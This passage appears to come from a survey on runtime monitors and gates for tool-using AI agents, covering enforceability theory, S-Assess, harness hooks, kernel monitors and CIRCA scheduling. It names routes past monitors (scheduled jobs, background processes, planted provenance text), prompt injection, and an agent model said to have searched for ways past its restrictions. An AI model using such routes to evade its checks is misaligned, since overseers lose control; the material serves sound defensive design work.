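The difference determines which of Leucker and Schallhart's three verdicts a monitor can reach. For the rule about last copies, the verdict can become false during a run, but it cannot become true while the agent might still delete something. For the report, it becomes true when the agent files one and cannot become false before the run ends. Some rules stay undecided throughout. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give the example of a research agent that must eventually cite a source after every search:

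- G(search → F cite)

G means "always" and F means "eventually". A rule that every search must eventually be cited can't be decided during the run, because an agent with an uncited search may still add the citation, and an agent that has cited everything may search again. AgentLTL therefore blocks calls only under rules that a partial trace can definitely break, and it checks the others after the run ends.

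Agent-C accepts a call if at least one possible continuation would satisfy every rule. When the agent tries to finish, a solver checks whether the run can end there without breaking a rule. If a required call is missing, the run may end with an error, and the guarantee covers only runs that end without an error. For rules about what must eventually happen, Agent-C can therefore only detect that the agent has failed.

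### What a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?*, by Shawn Ray, builds on Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor whose only power is to stop an execution can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to act on what has happened so far. If a constraint is not a safety property, some execution violates it even though, at every point along the way, that execution could still have gone on to comply. The monitor therefore either risks stopping an execution that would have complied or lets the violation happen.

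In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful monitor called an edit automaton, which can hold actions back and insert them later. For example, it can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, even though this rule is not a safety property. The automaton holds each payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releases the payment. If the confirmation never comes, the payment is never sent.

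This works only if the monitor can delay the payment and send it later. Ray studies gates without that option. They must decide on each tool call before it takes effect, and they cannot undo a call they have allowed. To enforce a constraint, such a gate must never let a violation through, and it must never block or change an action in a sequence that complies. Ray proves that a gate can do this for a constraint that at least one execution satisfies if and only if:

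- the constraint is a safety property, and
- the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise every sequence that has not yet broken it.

In Ray's model, this memory consists of a finite set of internal states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, which the gate can keep separately for each recipient.

One direction can be proved by constructing a gate that follows the sequence of allowed actions and refuses any action that would complete a bad prefix. The gate never refuses an action in a compliant sequence, because such a sequence has no bad prefix.

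To prove the other direction, we assume that a gate enforces a constraint that is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence of actions violates the constraint, even though every finite beginning of it can be extended to a compliant sequence. The gate must allow each action in the violating sequence when the agent proposes it, because the agent might still be following a compliant one. The gate therefore allows the entire violating sequence, which contradicts the assumption. Letting the gate replace a call with a different one does not enlarge the set of constraints it can enforce.

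Ray illustrates the theory with an assistant that can send email and transfer money.

| Rule | What the gate needs | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to any one recipient stay within a daily cap | A total for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock | Yes, exactly |
| The assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access | A record of whether the user has revoked access | Yes, exactly |
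| No personal data goes to an unapproved recipient | The approved list and a judge of what is personal data | Only as well as the judge |
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | Knowledge of what the agent will do later | No |

For the daily cap, the gate allows a transfer of v dollars to recipient k on day w if spent(k, w) + v ≤ c, where spent(k, w) is the total already sent to k that day and c is the cap. With a cap of $500 and $300 already sent to Bob, it would allow another $200 but block $250. Splitting the money into smaller transfers makes no difference, because the gate adds them up. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that supplied its own date could reset the total at any time. The rule limits each recipient separately, so an agent could still send $500 to each of twenty people on the same day.

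The revocation rule needs even less memory. Once the user revokes access, the gate blocks every message, and any message that got through would be an irreversible violation. But if the user revokes access in another program that does not notify the gate, the gate will keep allowing messages.

The rule about personal data is also a safety property, because an email cannot be unsent. The gate can look up the recipient on the approved list, but "contains personal data" has no exact test. A search for names and account numbers would miss a message that identifies someone by job and home town. The gate therefore needs a judge, such as a language model, which can make mistakes. Ray's theorem assumes correct answers to such questions, so in practice the gate applies the rule to whatever the judge recognises as personal data.

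The confirmation rule fails for a different reason. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and the assistant then stops, the rule is broken and the money is gone. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an assistant that was about to confirm. A better judge would not help, because the gate has to decide before the assistant either confirms or stops.

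Engineers could change the rule to "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A gate can enforce this rule, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed. They could also change the payment tool so that it creates a draft and sends the money only when the agent confirms it. This provides the delay an edit automaton needs.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a gate on simulated office projects in which a user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and repeats others. The gate refused cancelled steps, steps still waiting for another to finish, and repetitions that the user had not authorised. The agent also received a one-line instruction each turn. With a large Qwen model, the share of projects completed without error rose from 38 per cent with only the conversation to 84 per cent with the instruction and 98 per cent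 with both the instruction and the gate. The gate could not correct omissions. In another test, where the agent had to recognise from free text when it was time to act, enforcing a program's judgement made a smaller model perform worse than it did without help. These results fit Ray's distinction between facts that a gate can record exactly and conditions that need a judge.

### Common faults in constraints

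Some rules are too vague to test. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules for the household robot. One instruction, "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", does not specify which results are unsafe, and the model produced a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Wang and colleagues concluded that requirements need to be more precise before anyone translates them into AgentSpec rules.

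Other rules are precise but don't cover every harmful case. When o1 wrote rules to protect important configuration files, it sometimes covered only the files in its examples and missed similar ones. A rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle full of wine. For driving in fog or rain, o1 applied the speed limit only to the fast lane. Its rules caught 87 per cent of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. The household robot figure is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues give 95.56 per cent as both the share of hazardous cases the rules stopped and the rules' precision, which is the share of blocked cases that were hazardous.

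Omissions are harder to notice than excessive strictness. A rule that bans all pouring soon frustrates users, but a file name missing from a rule has no visible effect until an agent deletes that file. Listing what is allowed can reduce the danger. The handwritten pouring rule lists the things that may get wet, so if its writers forget an object, the robot refuses to pour on it. If the rule listed things that must stay dry instead, the robot could ruin a laptop that the writers forgot to include.

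A third fault is to make the rules as complex as the agent, which defeats Wallace's demand for simplicity. Complexity can also make rules impossible to analyze automatically. For example, an engineer might want a program to detect any rule that can never block anything, perhaps because of a mistake in its conditions. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule if the rule language includes two counters that can increase and decrease and that rules can test for zero. A program can do it for every rule in a restricted language where counters only increase and rules compare each one with a fixed number. The daily cap can be written in that language, but a rule that Bob must never receive more money than Alice cannot, because it compares two counters. A gate could still apply that rule to each transfer.

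## Placing the monitor and testing each action

A monitor can enforce a rule only on actions that reach it before they take effect. Which actions do so depends on where engineers put the monitor. Wallace classified the options by when the check happens, during planning or during execution, and by the monitor's relationship to the agent. An external monitor is a separate process that interacts with the agent only through channels in the environment, such as log files. An internal monitor is part of the agent, an arrangement Wallace calls self-assessment.

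| Placement | What the monitor sees | What it can do | What it needs from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| External, plan time | The plan the agent submits | Accept it, reject it or suggest changes | Honest disclosure of the plan |
| Internal, plan time | Each step the planner considers | Keep a step out of the plan | A planner that consults it |
| External, execution time | Actions visible from outside | Report an error after the action | Nothing |
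| Internal, execution time | Goals and candidate actions | Reject a candidate before the agent commits to it | Access to the candidates, and no interference with the monitor's data |

Weld and Etzioni's planner checks its plans against safety constraints during planning. Wallace also classes CIRCA, a control architecture for tasks with strict deadlines such as flying aircraft, as a system that checks at plan time. CIRCA does monitor execution, but only to start replanning when an unanticipated state arises.

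### Inside or outside the agent

During execution, an external monitor watches what the agent visibly does, which Wallace calls keyhole observation. It needs no help from the agent, and it can watch several agents at once. Suppose one agent clears space on the disk while another clears space on the backup server. The disk agent deletes an archive because a backup exists, and the other agent deletes the backup because the archive was on the disk when it looked. Each deletion looks sensible in that agent's own trace, and only a monitor that watches both agents has the information to connect the two deletions.

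However, such a monitor cannot detect a bad goal until the agent acts on it, and it misses any action it cannot observe. Wallace also thought it could only detect actions, not prevent them, because it relies on observing them.

An internal monitor can examine the options an agent is still weighing. It could reject the goal of emptying the archive folder before the agent proposes any deletions. Wallace argues that an agent cannot withhold its intentions from a monitor inside it. This is plausible for the rule-based agents Wallace worked with, which store their goals and candidate actions as explicit data. A language model, however, does not store its goals in a form that a rule can look up.

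Costantini, Dyoub and Pitoni, in *Reflection and Introspection for Humanized Intelligent Agents*, propose an internal check for agents written as logic programs. Whenever the agent tries to carry out an action, the interpreter running the program looks for higher-level rules about that action. A "solve" rule states when the action is acceptable, and a "solve_not" rule states when it is not. If both exist, the action goes ahead only if:

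- solve(action) succeeds, and
- solve_not(action) does not succeed.

The rules can depend on context, so an agent may be allowed to do something in a video game that it is forbidden to do when assisting citizens. The interpreter applies the rules automatically, so programmers do not have to remember to request the check.

An agent may be able to damage an internal monitor. Wallace's monitor, S-Assess, keeps its data in the same working memory as the agent's knowledge, so the agent must not overwrite that data. Wallace expected this to be easy for most agents, because S-Assess uses its own area of memory, and planned to add a read-only interface later. But Wallace's approach assumes that the agent's knowledge is faulty, and the monitor still works only if that agent doesn't overwrite its data. A separate area of memory is reasonable protection against ordinary programming mistakes, but it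 would do little against an agent that searches for ways past its restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

### How S-Assess filters an agent's choices

S-Assess is a library of 62 rules for Soar, an architecture for rule-based agents. A Soar agent decides what to do by identifying the possible operators (goals it could pursue or actions it could take), ranking them and then selecting one. S-Assess interrupts this process after the ranking.

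By then the library has two trees to compare: the constraint model, which engineers would normally load before the agent goes into use, and the execution model of what the agent has done so far. For each decision, S-Assess works as follows:

1. It adds a temporary node to the execution model in the position of the next step.
2. It places one of the agent's candidates in that node.
3. It compares the node and its siblings with the corresponding part of the constraint model.
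4. It rejects the candidate if the constraint model has no matching node under the current goal, or if the candidate would break a required order. Otherwise it leaves the candidate alone.
5. It repeats the test for the other candidates, then returns the acceptable ones in the agent's own order of preference.

Suppose a cooking agent has just taken food from the cupboard. The constraint model requires it to get food, heat it and then eat it, and allows it to set the table at any point before eating. The agent proposes four operators with these scores:

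| Candidate | Agent's score | Comparison with the constraint model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 9 | Heating must come first | Rejected |
| Heat the food | 6 | Consistent | Kept, now ranked first |
| Wash the car | 5 | No matching node under this goal | Rejected |
| Set the table | 3 | Consistent | Kept, ranked second |

The agent heats the food because it ranks that action highest among those permitted. The monitor does not need to determine which permitted action is best, so its model can be simpler than the agent's knowledge. If the monitor rejects every candidate, S-Assess raises an exception, and the agent or a person decides how to respond.

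The interruption requires a change to the agent. Soar agents normally label operators with built-in preferences such as "best", and Soar commits to a choice as soon as it has them. Wallace therefore has agents assign numbers, which Soar does not act on by itself. S-Assess tests the operators and then gives Soar the built-in preferences. Two simple rules can also convert the numbers into preferences without any test, so engineers can run the same agent with the monitor switched off.

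An agent that follows a finished plan may propose only one operator at a time. S-Assess can then only accept or reject that operator, and a rejection must start replanning or the agent may get stuck. Wallace suggests also using the library during planning, when the agent still has alternatives to compare.

Wallace tested S-Assess on the food-seeking agent, which kept to its constraints in all 300 runs. On its own, the agent might preheat the oven repeatedly and would satisfy its hunger only by chance. The six constraint models differed in how much they prescribed. One fixed the order of every action, while others fixed only part of the order, made some actions optional or allowed only some of the actions the agent proposed.

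This result mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because a filter that removes every inconsistent candidate will produce consistent behaviour unless it has a bug. With only six actions, an engineer can write a complete model by hand. The test also did not measure how often the checks rejected useful actions.

Later work gives a reason to expect such rejections in larger tasks. Wallace used a related tree to compare agents' behaviour with experts' in simulated urban combat. Some actions were opportunistic, meaning the agent responded to an event without abandoning its current goal. These actions could occur almost anywhere in the tree and caused false alarms. When Wallace left them out of the comparison, a measure of how many reported errors were genuine rose from an average of 0.18 to 0.35, excluding cases where the method found no real errors. But the comparison could no longer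 find errors in those actions.

That study compared recorded behaviour, so a false alarm wasted only an engineer's time. In S-Assess, the same mismatch would block the action. If the cooking agent proposed to put out a kitchen fire, S-Assess would block this unless somebody had included it in the library under the goal of preparing food.

### A gate in the path of each tool call

A language model only requests a tool call, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries it out. Engineers can therefore put a monitor outside the model and still stop an action before it happens, which Wallace's external observer could not do.

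*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook, a piece of code that the harness runs before every tool call. The harness waits for the hook's decision before continuing. The coding tools Cursor and Claude Code offer such hooks, as do LangChain and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents. Running the check in the harness protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. If a planted email leads the model to request a payment, the harness still runs the check. The hook does not show why the model requested the call, so it lacks the access to goals that S-Assess had.

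The tests can be small. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short Python programs that check a tool call's arguments and the current state of the database. They guard against silent corruption, where a tool accepts a change that breaks the policy, reports no error and leaves the task impossible to complete correctly. Blocking such changes can increase the number of tasks an agent completes, though engineers often expect a safety gate to reduce it.

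A gate on tool calls cannot control what the agent does by other means. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and worked out which of them a monitor can check from each of several positions. A monitor can run in the harness, in a gateway on the network route between the harness and its tools, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files and networks.

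| Position | What the monitor can inspect | Paths it always checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The full content of requests to tools | 1 of 15, or 3 if requests to local tool servers also pass through it |
| Harness | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 of 15 |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and the history of processes | Up to 13 of 15 |

A monitor in the kernel covers the most paths but has the least context. It can detect that a process is removing a file, but not which tool call or conversation led to the removal. It also has to separate the agent's activity from that of every other program on the machine.

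Five paths bypass a monitor placed anywhere outside the kernel. They include file operations that a tool's own code performs directly, background processes that outlast the call that started them, and jobs the agent hands to a scheduler. If the disk agent scheduled the archive's deletion for 3 a.m., a gate might examine the scheduling command, but the deletion itself would run unchecked.

Toyoda and colleagues tested several products by replaying a script of 15 actions and recording what happened in the kernel. A harness check combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, used the network directly or read credentials, took effect unchecked in every run. ActPlane, a kernel monitor, checked seven of those eight actions but missed one network message and all seven tool calls, because it tracks only some kernel events.

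The script covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on analysis of the designs. "Checked" means only that an action reached a monitor, and the monitor may still have returned the wrong result. The measurements nonetheless support combining a monitor in the harness with one in the kernel, as Toyoda and colleagues recommend. Adding a gateway to a harness check would give the monitors more to inspect but leave all five escaping paths open.

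Engineers can also close a path instead of monitoring it. In some runs, the network setup blocked all outgoing traffic that bypassed the gateway, which stopped both of the script's direct connections. The agent loses any legitimate use of the path, but nobody has to write rules for that path.

### Before the call, after the result and at the end

A gate on tool calls can follow the same basic procedure as S-Assess, with the trace in place of the execution model. Unlike S-Assess, it must also deal with results. Write aₖ for the agent's k-th call, rₖ for the result and hₖ for the trace up to and including that result. The monitor then makes three kinds of test:

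- before call k, it tests aₖ against hₖ₋₁ and any new reading of the world that the rule requires
- after call k, it adds (aₖ, rₖ) to the trace and tests whatever depends on rₖ
- when the agent proposes to finish, it tests whether any obligations remain.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers record and trace agents' actions, lists questions to ask before an important tool call. They include whether the agent is allowed to use the tool, whether the user wanted the action, and whether sensitive arguments came from a trusted source. The trace can help answer all of these only if it contains the relevant events.

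Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested monitors that read nothing but the trace. One of their rules requires approval before any destructive action:

- □ ∀a: destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier time". In one recorded run, an agent searched a database, read an entry, got approval to delete it and then deleted it. The monitor ignored the two harmless calls, found the approval before the deletion and raised no alarm. In another run, an agent exported data without approval, and the monitor raised an alarm under a similar rule for exports. Unlike the backup rule in Agent-C, this simple deletion rule does not tie the approval to a particular file.

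Their results also show the importance of testing a call before it runs. They replayed 1,931 successful attacks from AgentDojo, the set of test tasks that Lilienthal and Hong also used. Five rules of this kind raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of the attacks and only at that call in another 17.7 per cent. On STAC, a collection of 483 attacks made up of calls that look harmless one by one, the figures were 11.8 and 61.5 per cent, partly because STAC leaves the harmful action until last. A monitor that read only completed actions would have raised every final-call alarm too late to stop the harmful action.

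These figures overstate what a gate could achieve in practice. The same rules raised alarms on 29.3 per cent of harmless AgentDojo runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action, whether or not a user had wanted it. Because Kekatos and colleagues replayed recordings, no agent could try something else after a block.

The monitor needs to test the result of a call separately because the result does not exist when the gate makes its first decision. The gate can establish that the disk agent is allowed to copy the archive to tape, but it cannot determine in advance whether the copy will succeed. In the earlier example of the full tape, the copying program reported success even though the copy was incomplete. A monitor that relied on that report would allow the deletion. A monitor that compared the sizes of the copy and the original would find the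 mismatch and continue to block the deletion, which would preserve the original archive.

Results also supply the values that an agent uses in later calls. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay a caterer. The agent looks up the caterer in the company's vendor records, and the result activates permission for one payment to the account listed there. The monitor records which tool, record and field each value came from. If the agent uses a different account number from an attacker's email, the payment fails the test because that number did not come from a vendor record.

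This record of origins needs protection too. Kekatos and colleagues found that planting one line of text let an attacker hide 94 to 99 per cent of the runs that a simple check of each value's origin would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it stopped the attack without causing more alarms on harmless runs.

In *Trident*'s design, a successful payment uses up the permission. A declined transaction would leave the caterer unpaid if the monitor cancelled the permission as soon as the agent proposed the payment, and the agent could pay twice if the monitor never cancelled it. A timeout is harder to handle, because the payment may have gone through even though no result came back. The safe course is to suspend the permission until a query to the payment system shows whether it did.

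The monitor can use the result of an action to restrict later actions as well as permit them. Suppose the agent opens a spreadsheet with a neutral file name and finds staff medical records in it. No test of the request to open the file could have revealed this. After reading the result, the monitor can forbid the agent to send the contents to anyone outside the company. The monitor needs a judge to recognise medical records, and the judge can make mistakes.

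Some rules create duties that the agent must fulfil later. The monitor can keep them in a set O and update the set after each result:

- Oₖ = (Oₖ₋₁ ∪ new duties) minus duties now fulfilled

If the agent must notify the owner of every file it deletes, a successful deletion adds a duty to O and a delivered message removes it. Failed deletions and undelivered messages should leave O unchanged, so this test also has to use results. When the agent announces that it has finished, the harness can refuse to close the task while O contains anything, which at least prevents the agent from reporting an incomplete task as complete.

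### When the world changes between the test and the effect

Even when a test comes immediately before a call, the world can change between the two. Costantini and colleagues recommend confirming after a check that the context is still the same. This catches changes that happened during the check, but the world can still change between the confirmation and the call.

The interval can fall within a single action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studied agents that operate web browsers by choosing a target on a page and then clicking it. The page may change before the click, so that the click the gate approved now does something different. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that researchers found this problem to be common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents.

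Automatic tools are not yet good at finding these intervals. Lilienthal and Hong had GPT-4o read the descriptions of an agent's tools and label the pairs in which one call might rely on something an earlier call had read. A monitor that watched for those pairs detected only 25 per cent of the vulnerable tasks when it checked the test set's reference solutions, and 14 per cent when it checked sequences the agent had planned. When Lilienthal and Hong labelled the tasks by hand, they had considered what each task assumes, which tool descriptions do not show. Rewriting users' requests to discourage vulnerable plans reduced the number of them only from 55 to 53.

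Operating systems handle this problem with locks, which keep other programs from changing something while it is in use, and atomic operations, which combine a test and an action so that nothing can happen between them. The disk agent's delete tool could use a lock. It would place a hold on the archive's copy on the backup server, confirm that the copy exists, delete the archive and then release the hold. This closes the interval only if the backup server supports holds and every program that can remove a copy, including the purge job, skips copies on hold. The agent's engineers may have no control over either condition.

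## Deciding what to sense and how often

When an agent cannot keep a fact from changing, its monitor has to rely on readings, which are always out of date. Taking a camera image, interpreting it and finishing the action all take time, and the world can change during any of these steps. Continuous monitoring would not remove these delays, and it is impractical for most agents because a sensor or processor that is busy with one test cannot run another.

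In *Predictive sufficiency and the use of stored internal state*, Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1994) call the delay between a reading and the action that relies on it the sense/act gap. An agent that acts on a reading is in effect predicting that nothing important will change during the gap. Musliner and colleagues wanted to prove, for each action, that the gap is short enough for this prediction to hold. Many robot builders of the time instead tried to make their robots react as fast as possible, which Musliner and colleagues object leaves less time for the prediction to go wrong but does not prove it right.

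### Planner, scheduler and real-time subsystem

*World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) demonstrates CIRCA, a control architecture for tasks with strict deadlines, on a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. The arm must never let a part fall off the end of the belt. It must also press a button within 30 seconds of an emergency light coming on.

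Planning takes an unpredictable amount of time, and the belt keeps moving meanwhile. CIRCA therefore divides the work among three components. The planner works out which reactions the agent needs to stay safe and make progress. The scheduler arranges those reactions in a repeating loop. The real-time subsystem runs the loop and does nothing else, so its timing is predictable. When a part of an unfamiliar shape arrives, the loop puts it on a table and notifies the planner, which can take as long as it needs to work out how to pack it. This division works only for tasks in which a fixed set of reactions can keep the agent safe indefinitely, as when a mobile robot stops and waits for instructions.

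Each reaction is a test-action pair. One pair for the robot arm reads:

- test: the gripper holds a part, and the part is rectangular
- action: place the part in the box
- worst-case time: 0.2 seconds for the test and 2.5 seconds for the action
- maximum period: 11.2 seconds

The maximum period is the longest time the loop may leave between two runs of the pair. Here it ensures that the arm finishes with one part before the next arrives.

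The planner derives these periods from a world model with three kinds of transition between states:

- An event, such as the emergency light coming on, can happen at any moment, so its minimum delay is zero.
- A temporal transition happens because time passes, as when the next part pushes the last one off the belt. Its minimum delay is greater than zero.
- An action transition is a change that the agent makes. Its maximum delay depends on how often the loop runs the pair.

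In the worst case, a dangerous state begins just after a test has taken its reading. The agent then notices nothing until the next run, a full period later, and still needs time to finish the test and the action. Write P for the period, w for the worst-case time of the test and action together, and d for the minimum delay before failure. The agent is safe if:

- P + w < d

If an event caused failure immediately, d would be zero and CIRCA could not check often enough to prevent it. CIRCA can therefore guarantee safety only where some time always passes between the first sign of danger and the harm.

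Several actions may have to share one deadline. If the light comes on while the arm is carrying a part, the arm must stop, put the part on the table and then press the button. The 30 seconds start when the light comes on, so the periods and worst-case times of all three pairs must add up to less than 30.

### How long a reading remains useful

Musliner and colleagues call the time during which a reading still proves a fact its interval of predictive sufficiency. Suppose an agent takes a reading at time t, and some condition must then remain true for at least m seconds. If the action needs that condition until time u, the reading is sufficient when:

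- u ≤ t + m

The value of m comes from knowledge of how the world behaves, because the reading alone describes only time t.

The first example is a driverless car at a traffic light. The light stays green for at least 25 seconds, then yellow for at least 5, then red for at least 60. The car needs at most 3 seconds to detect the colour and cross. It may be in the intersection on green or yellow but not on red.

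If the car sees green, it cannot determine how much of the 25 seconds is left, and the light may turn yellow immediately after the reading. Even then, at least 5 seconds remain before red, and the car needs only 3, so it can start. If the car sees yellow, the light may already have been yellow for almost 5 seconds and could turn red immediately, so the car must never start on yellow.

The proof works because the car needs the light to be "not red", which lasts longer than "green". Engineers can sometimes create such a margin by moving a sensor. Musliner and colleagues imagine a system that checks sensors on a building's doors before demolishing it with explosives. Someone could enter after the check but before the explosion. A ring of sensors several metres from the building solves this, because a person outside the ring needs time to reach the door. If the ring were 20 metres out and nobody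 could run faster than 10 metres a second, a clear reading would guarantee that nobody could reach the door for at least 2 seconds, provided that nobody was already inside the ring.

The disk agent's catalogue lookup has no such interval, since the server may purge a copy at any moment. If the server announced every purge in the catalogue an hour ahead, the announcement would give advance warning, as the yellow light does. An agent that found a copy and no announcement could then justify any deletion that finished within an hour of the lookup.

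### How often to check

The traffic-light proof doesn't depend on how often the car looks at the light. A car that never looks will never enter the intersection on red, though it will also never cross. This kind of proof is enough for a goal without a deadline. The conveyor has a deadline, so the robot must also look often enough to meet it.

A part that reaches the end of the belt lies still until the next part arrives, at least 10 seconds later, and pushes it off. Picking it up takes 3 seconds. Suppose the robot checks the end of the belt every P seconds. If one check finds no part and the next finds one, the part arrived at most P seconds ago. It will therefore stay for at least another 10 − P seconds, which must be longer than the pickup:

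- 10 − P > 3, so P < 7

If the robot checks every 6 seconds, a part that arrives just after a check goes undetected for 6 seconds. The pickup takes another 3 seconds, so the part is off the belt after 9 seconds, with a second to spare. If the robot checked every 8 seconds, the pickup could end as late as 11 seconds after the part arrived, when the part might already be on the floor. The robot would still detect every part before it fell, but sometimes too late to pick it up. If the pickup took 10 seconds, no checking frequency would be high enough.

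The 10 seconds come from the layout of the belt, which moves at 1 inch a second with parts at least 10 inches apart. Minimum durations can also come from experience, as when drivers learn that no green light lasts less than 5 seconds. Experience is weaker support for a guarantee, because the shortest duration anyone has seen may not be the shortest possible. The assumed spacing on the belt can also be wrong. If a worker loaded two parts 6 inches apart, the robot's 6-second period could be too long. CIRCA did not learn durations and had only rudimentary methods for calculating them.

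The same method works for software. Take the rule that the 1,000-gigabyte disk must never be more than 95 per cent full. Suppose that programs write at most 2 gigabytes a minute in total, that clearing space takes 5 minutes, and that the agent starts clearing when a reading shows 900 gigabytes or more. The disk takes at least 25 minutes to go from 900 to 950 gigabytes, and clearing takes 5 of those minutes, so the agent must take readings less than 20 minutes apart. Taking them every second would not make the guarantee stronger.

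### When the checks do not fit

Each test-action pair reserves a share of the processor equal to its worst-case time divided by its period. The shares cannot add up to more than 1:

- w₁/P₁ + w₂/P₂ + … + wₙ/Pₙ ≤ 1

These figures are invented. Suppose a robot runs one pair at a time and starts with the first two pairs in the table. They need 0.83 of the processor's time and fit into a loop that takes 5 seconds. Then an engineer improves the world model by adding a state in which a person reaches into the robot's work area, and that state needs its own reaction.

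| Test and action | Reserved time | Must run every | Share of the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a part | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.50 |
| Answer the emergency light | 2 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.33 |
| Stop for a person's hand | 1 second | 5 seconds | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 1.03 |

In any 30 seconds, the robot would need 15 seconds for parts, 10 for the light and 6 for hands. That adds up to 31 seconds, so no schedule exists. The planner could find the old schedule only because its model left people out. That schedule was no safer for the person, since it included no reaction to a hand. CIRCA at least detects such an overload before the plan runs. In a system that just works as fast as it can, the overload might become apparent only when the system fails.

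Real plans can come close to the limit. *The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) gives three sample pairs for the robot arm, whose reserved times, each divided by its period, add up to 0.84. Two of the three pick up parts, one for familiar shapes and one for unfamiliar ones. The robot never needs both for the same part, but a simple scheduler reserves time for both. Musliner and colleagues called their scheduler the weak link in the system and wanted one that could recognise such cases.

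Reserving time for the worst case also means the processor is often idle. If a test finds that no action is needed, CIRCA can use the time reserved for that action to run other reactions that carry no guarantee.

The pairs' shares of running time must total at most 1, but that is not always enough for every pair to run on time. Musliner and colleagues give an example with two pairs, one taking 10 milliseconds and the other 100. Their first method of choosing periods had the short pair run every 35 milliseconds and the long one about every 354. The shares total only 0.57, but CIRCA cannot interrupt a pair once it has started, so each run of the long pair makes the short one late. Their revised method gives the pairs periods of 117 and 272 milliseconds. A loop that runs each pair once takes 110 milliseconds, so it meets both periods.

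### What each remedy gives up

Engineers have several ways to make an overloaded schedule fit, and each has a drawback. The table applies some of these methods to the invented robot.

| Remedy | Effect on the schedule | What the robot gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the state with the hand | The other pairs fit in 5 seconds | Any planned protection for the person |
| Halve the time for the hand check | A 6-second loop can run it twice | Some protection against errors in the model |
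| Move the hand sensor outward to gain a second's warning | All three pairs fit exactly in 6 seconds | Some work, because more people set it off |
| Pick up parts in 2 seconds instead of 3 | All three pairs fit in 5 seconds | Care in handling |
| Run the belt at half speed | The total falls to 0.72, but no schedule exists | Output |

The slower belt fails for the same reason as the 35-millisecond period. At half speed, parts arrive at least 20 seconds apart, so the robot could check for them every 16 seconds. But each pickup still occupies the robot for 3 seconds. To keep the hand checks no more than 5 seconds apart, the robot has to run one just before the pickup and another just after it. Two successive checks of the emergency light then start at least 7 seconds apart, which exceeds the 6-second limit.

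Leaving out states is often unavoidable. *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2003) applies a later version of CIRCA to simulated uncrewed aircraft, which may face more threats than they can monitor. An aircraft can use its sensors mainly to detect missiles on the way in, then mainly to recognise targets once it arrives. In each phase it plans for the likeliest or most hazardous threats and may have to ignore the others, although another aircraft in the team can sometimes handle one of them. Likelihood alone is a poor guide to which states to leave out. In the invented example, a hand in the work area may be the rarest state, but it is the one in which a person gets hurt. Tests for the omitted states can at least detect when one occurs.

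An agent can also keep a reaction but stop guaranteeing it. Musliner, Shin and Durfee (1994), in *Automating the Design of Real-Time Reactive Systems*, made parts and emergency alerts arrive too often for CIRCA to schedule both. CIRCA then reclassified a dropped part as undesirable instead of catastrophic and picked up parts only when it had spare time. It could still guarantee a response to alerts, but it dropped more parts as arrivals became more frequent.

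In another experiment, the arm could place parts precisely in 4 seconds or roughly in 2.5. With the rougher method, CIRCA could guarantee its responses when parts arrived faster. Over 100 trials, however, the average density of the packed boxes fell from 70 to 59 per cent, and the average number of parts in a box from 45 to 26. This loss was purely economic, which makes it easier to accept than a missing safety check.

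A test takes less time if it checks fewer features. CIRCA's planner initially planned for the robot to press the emergency button in four states, each with 11 features. It then found that two features, an active emergency and an empty gripper, were enough to tell those states from every other state the robot could reach. The shorter test omits a condition that the action requires, that the arm is free, because the other two imply it in every reachable state. But this reasoning covers only states in the model, so in an unforeseen state the short test might trigger an action that the full test would have prevented.

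Several tests can also share one reading, which takes the robot's camera 0.1 seconds to produce, if it stays valid for long enough. However, the maximum time between checks must be reduced by the age of the stored reading. If the conveyor robot might act on a picture 2 seconds old, its checks must be less than 5 seconds apart instead of less than 7. Musliner and colleagues were still working on a way for CIRCA to plan this automatically.

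Coarser models mainly save planning time. *Dynamic Abstraction Planning* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) describes a planner that starts with very few distinctions between states and adds one only when it cannot find a satisfactory plan without it. For example, whether the gripper holds a part matters to the emergency response only when the light is on. On one of the largest problems anyone had given CIRCA, the method reduced the number of states examined from 826 to 89 and the running time from 222 seconds to 1.13. It is designed to preserve the safety guarantee, although the first plan it finds may be worse at achieving the agent's other goals.

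That comparison makes the new planner look somewhat better than it is, because the prototype did not yet derive all the timing requirements. A coarser model does not by itself give the real-time subsystem more time, but it may help indirectly, since the new planner needed three descriptions to cover the states in which the robot should press the button, while the old one listed 54. The method did not help on a small test problem whose states had only one feature, because there was no feature to leave out.

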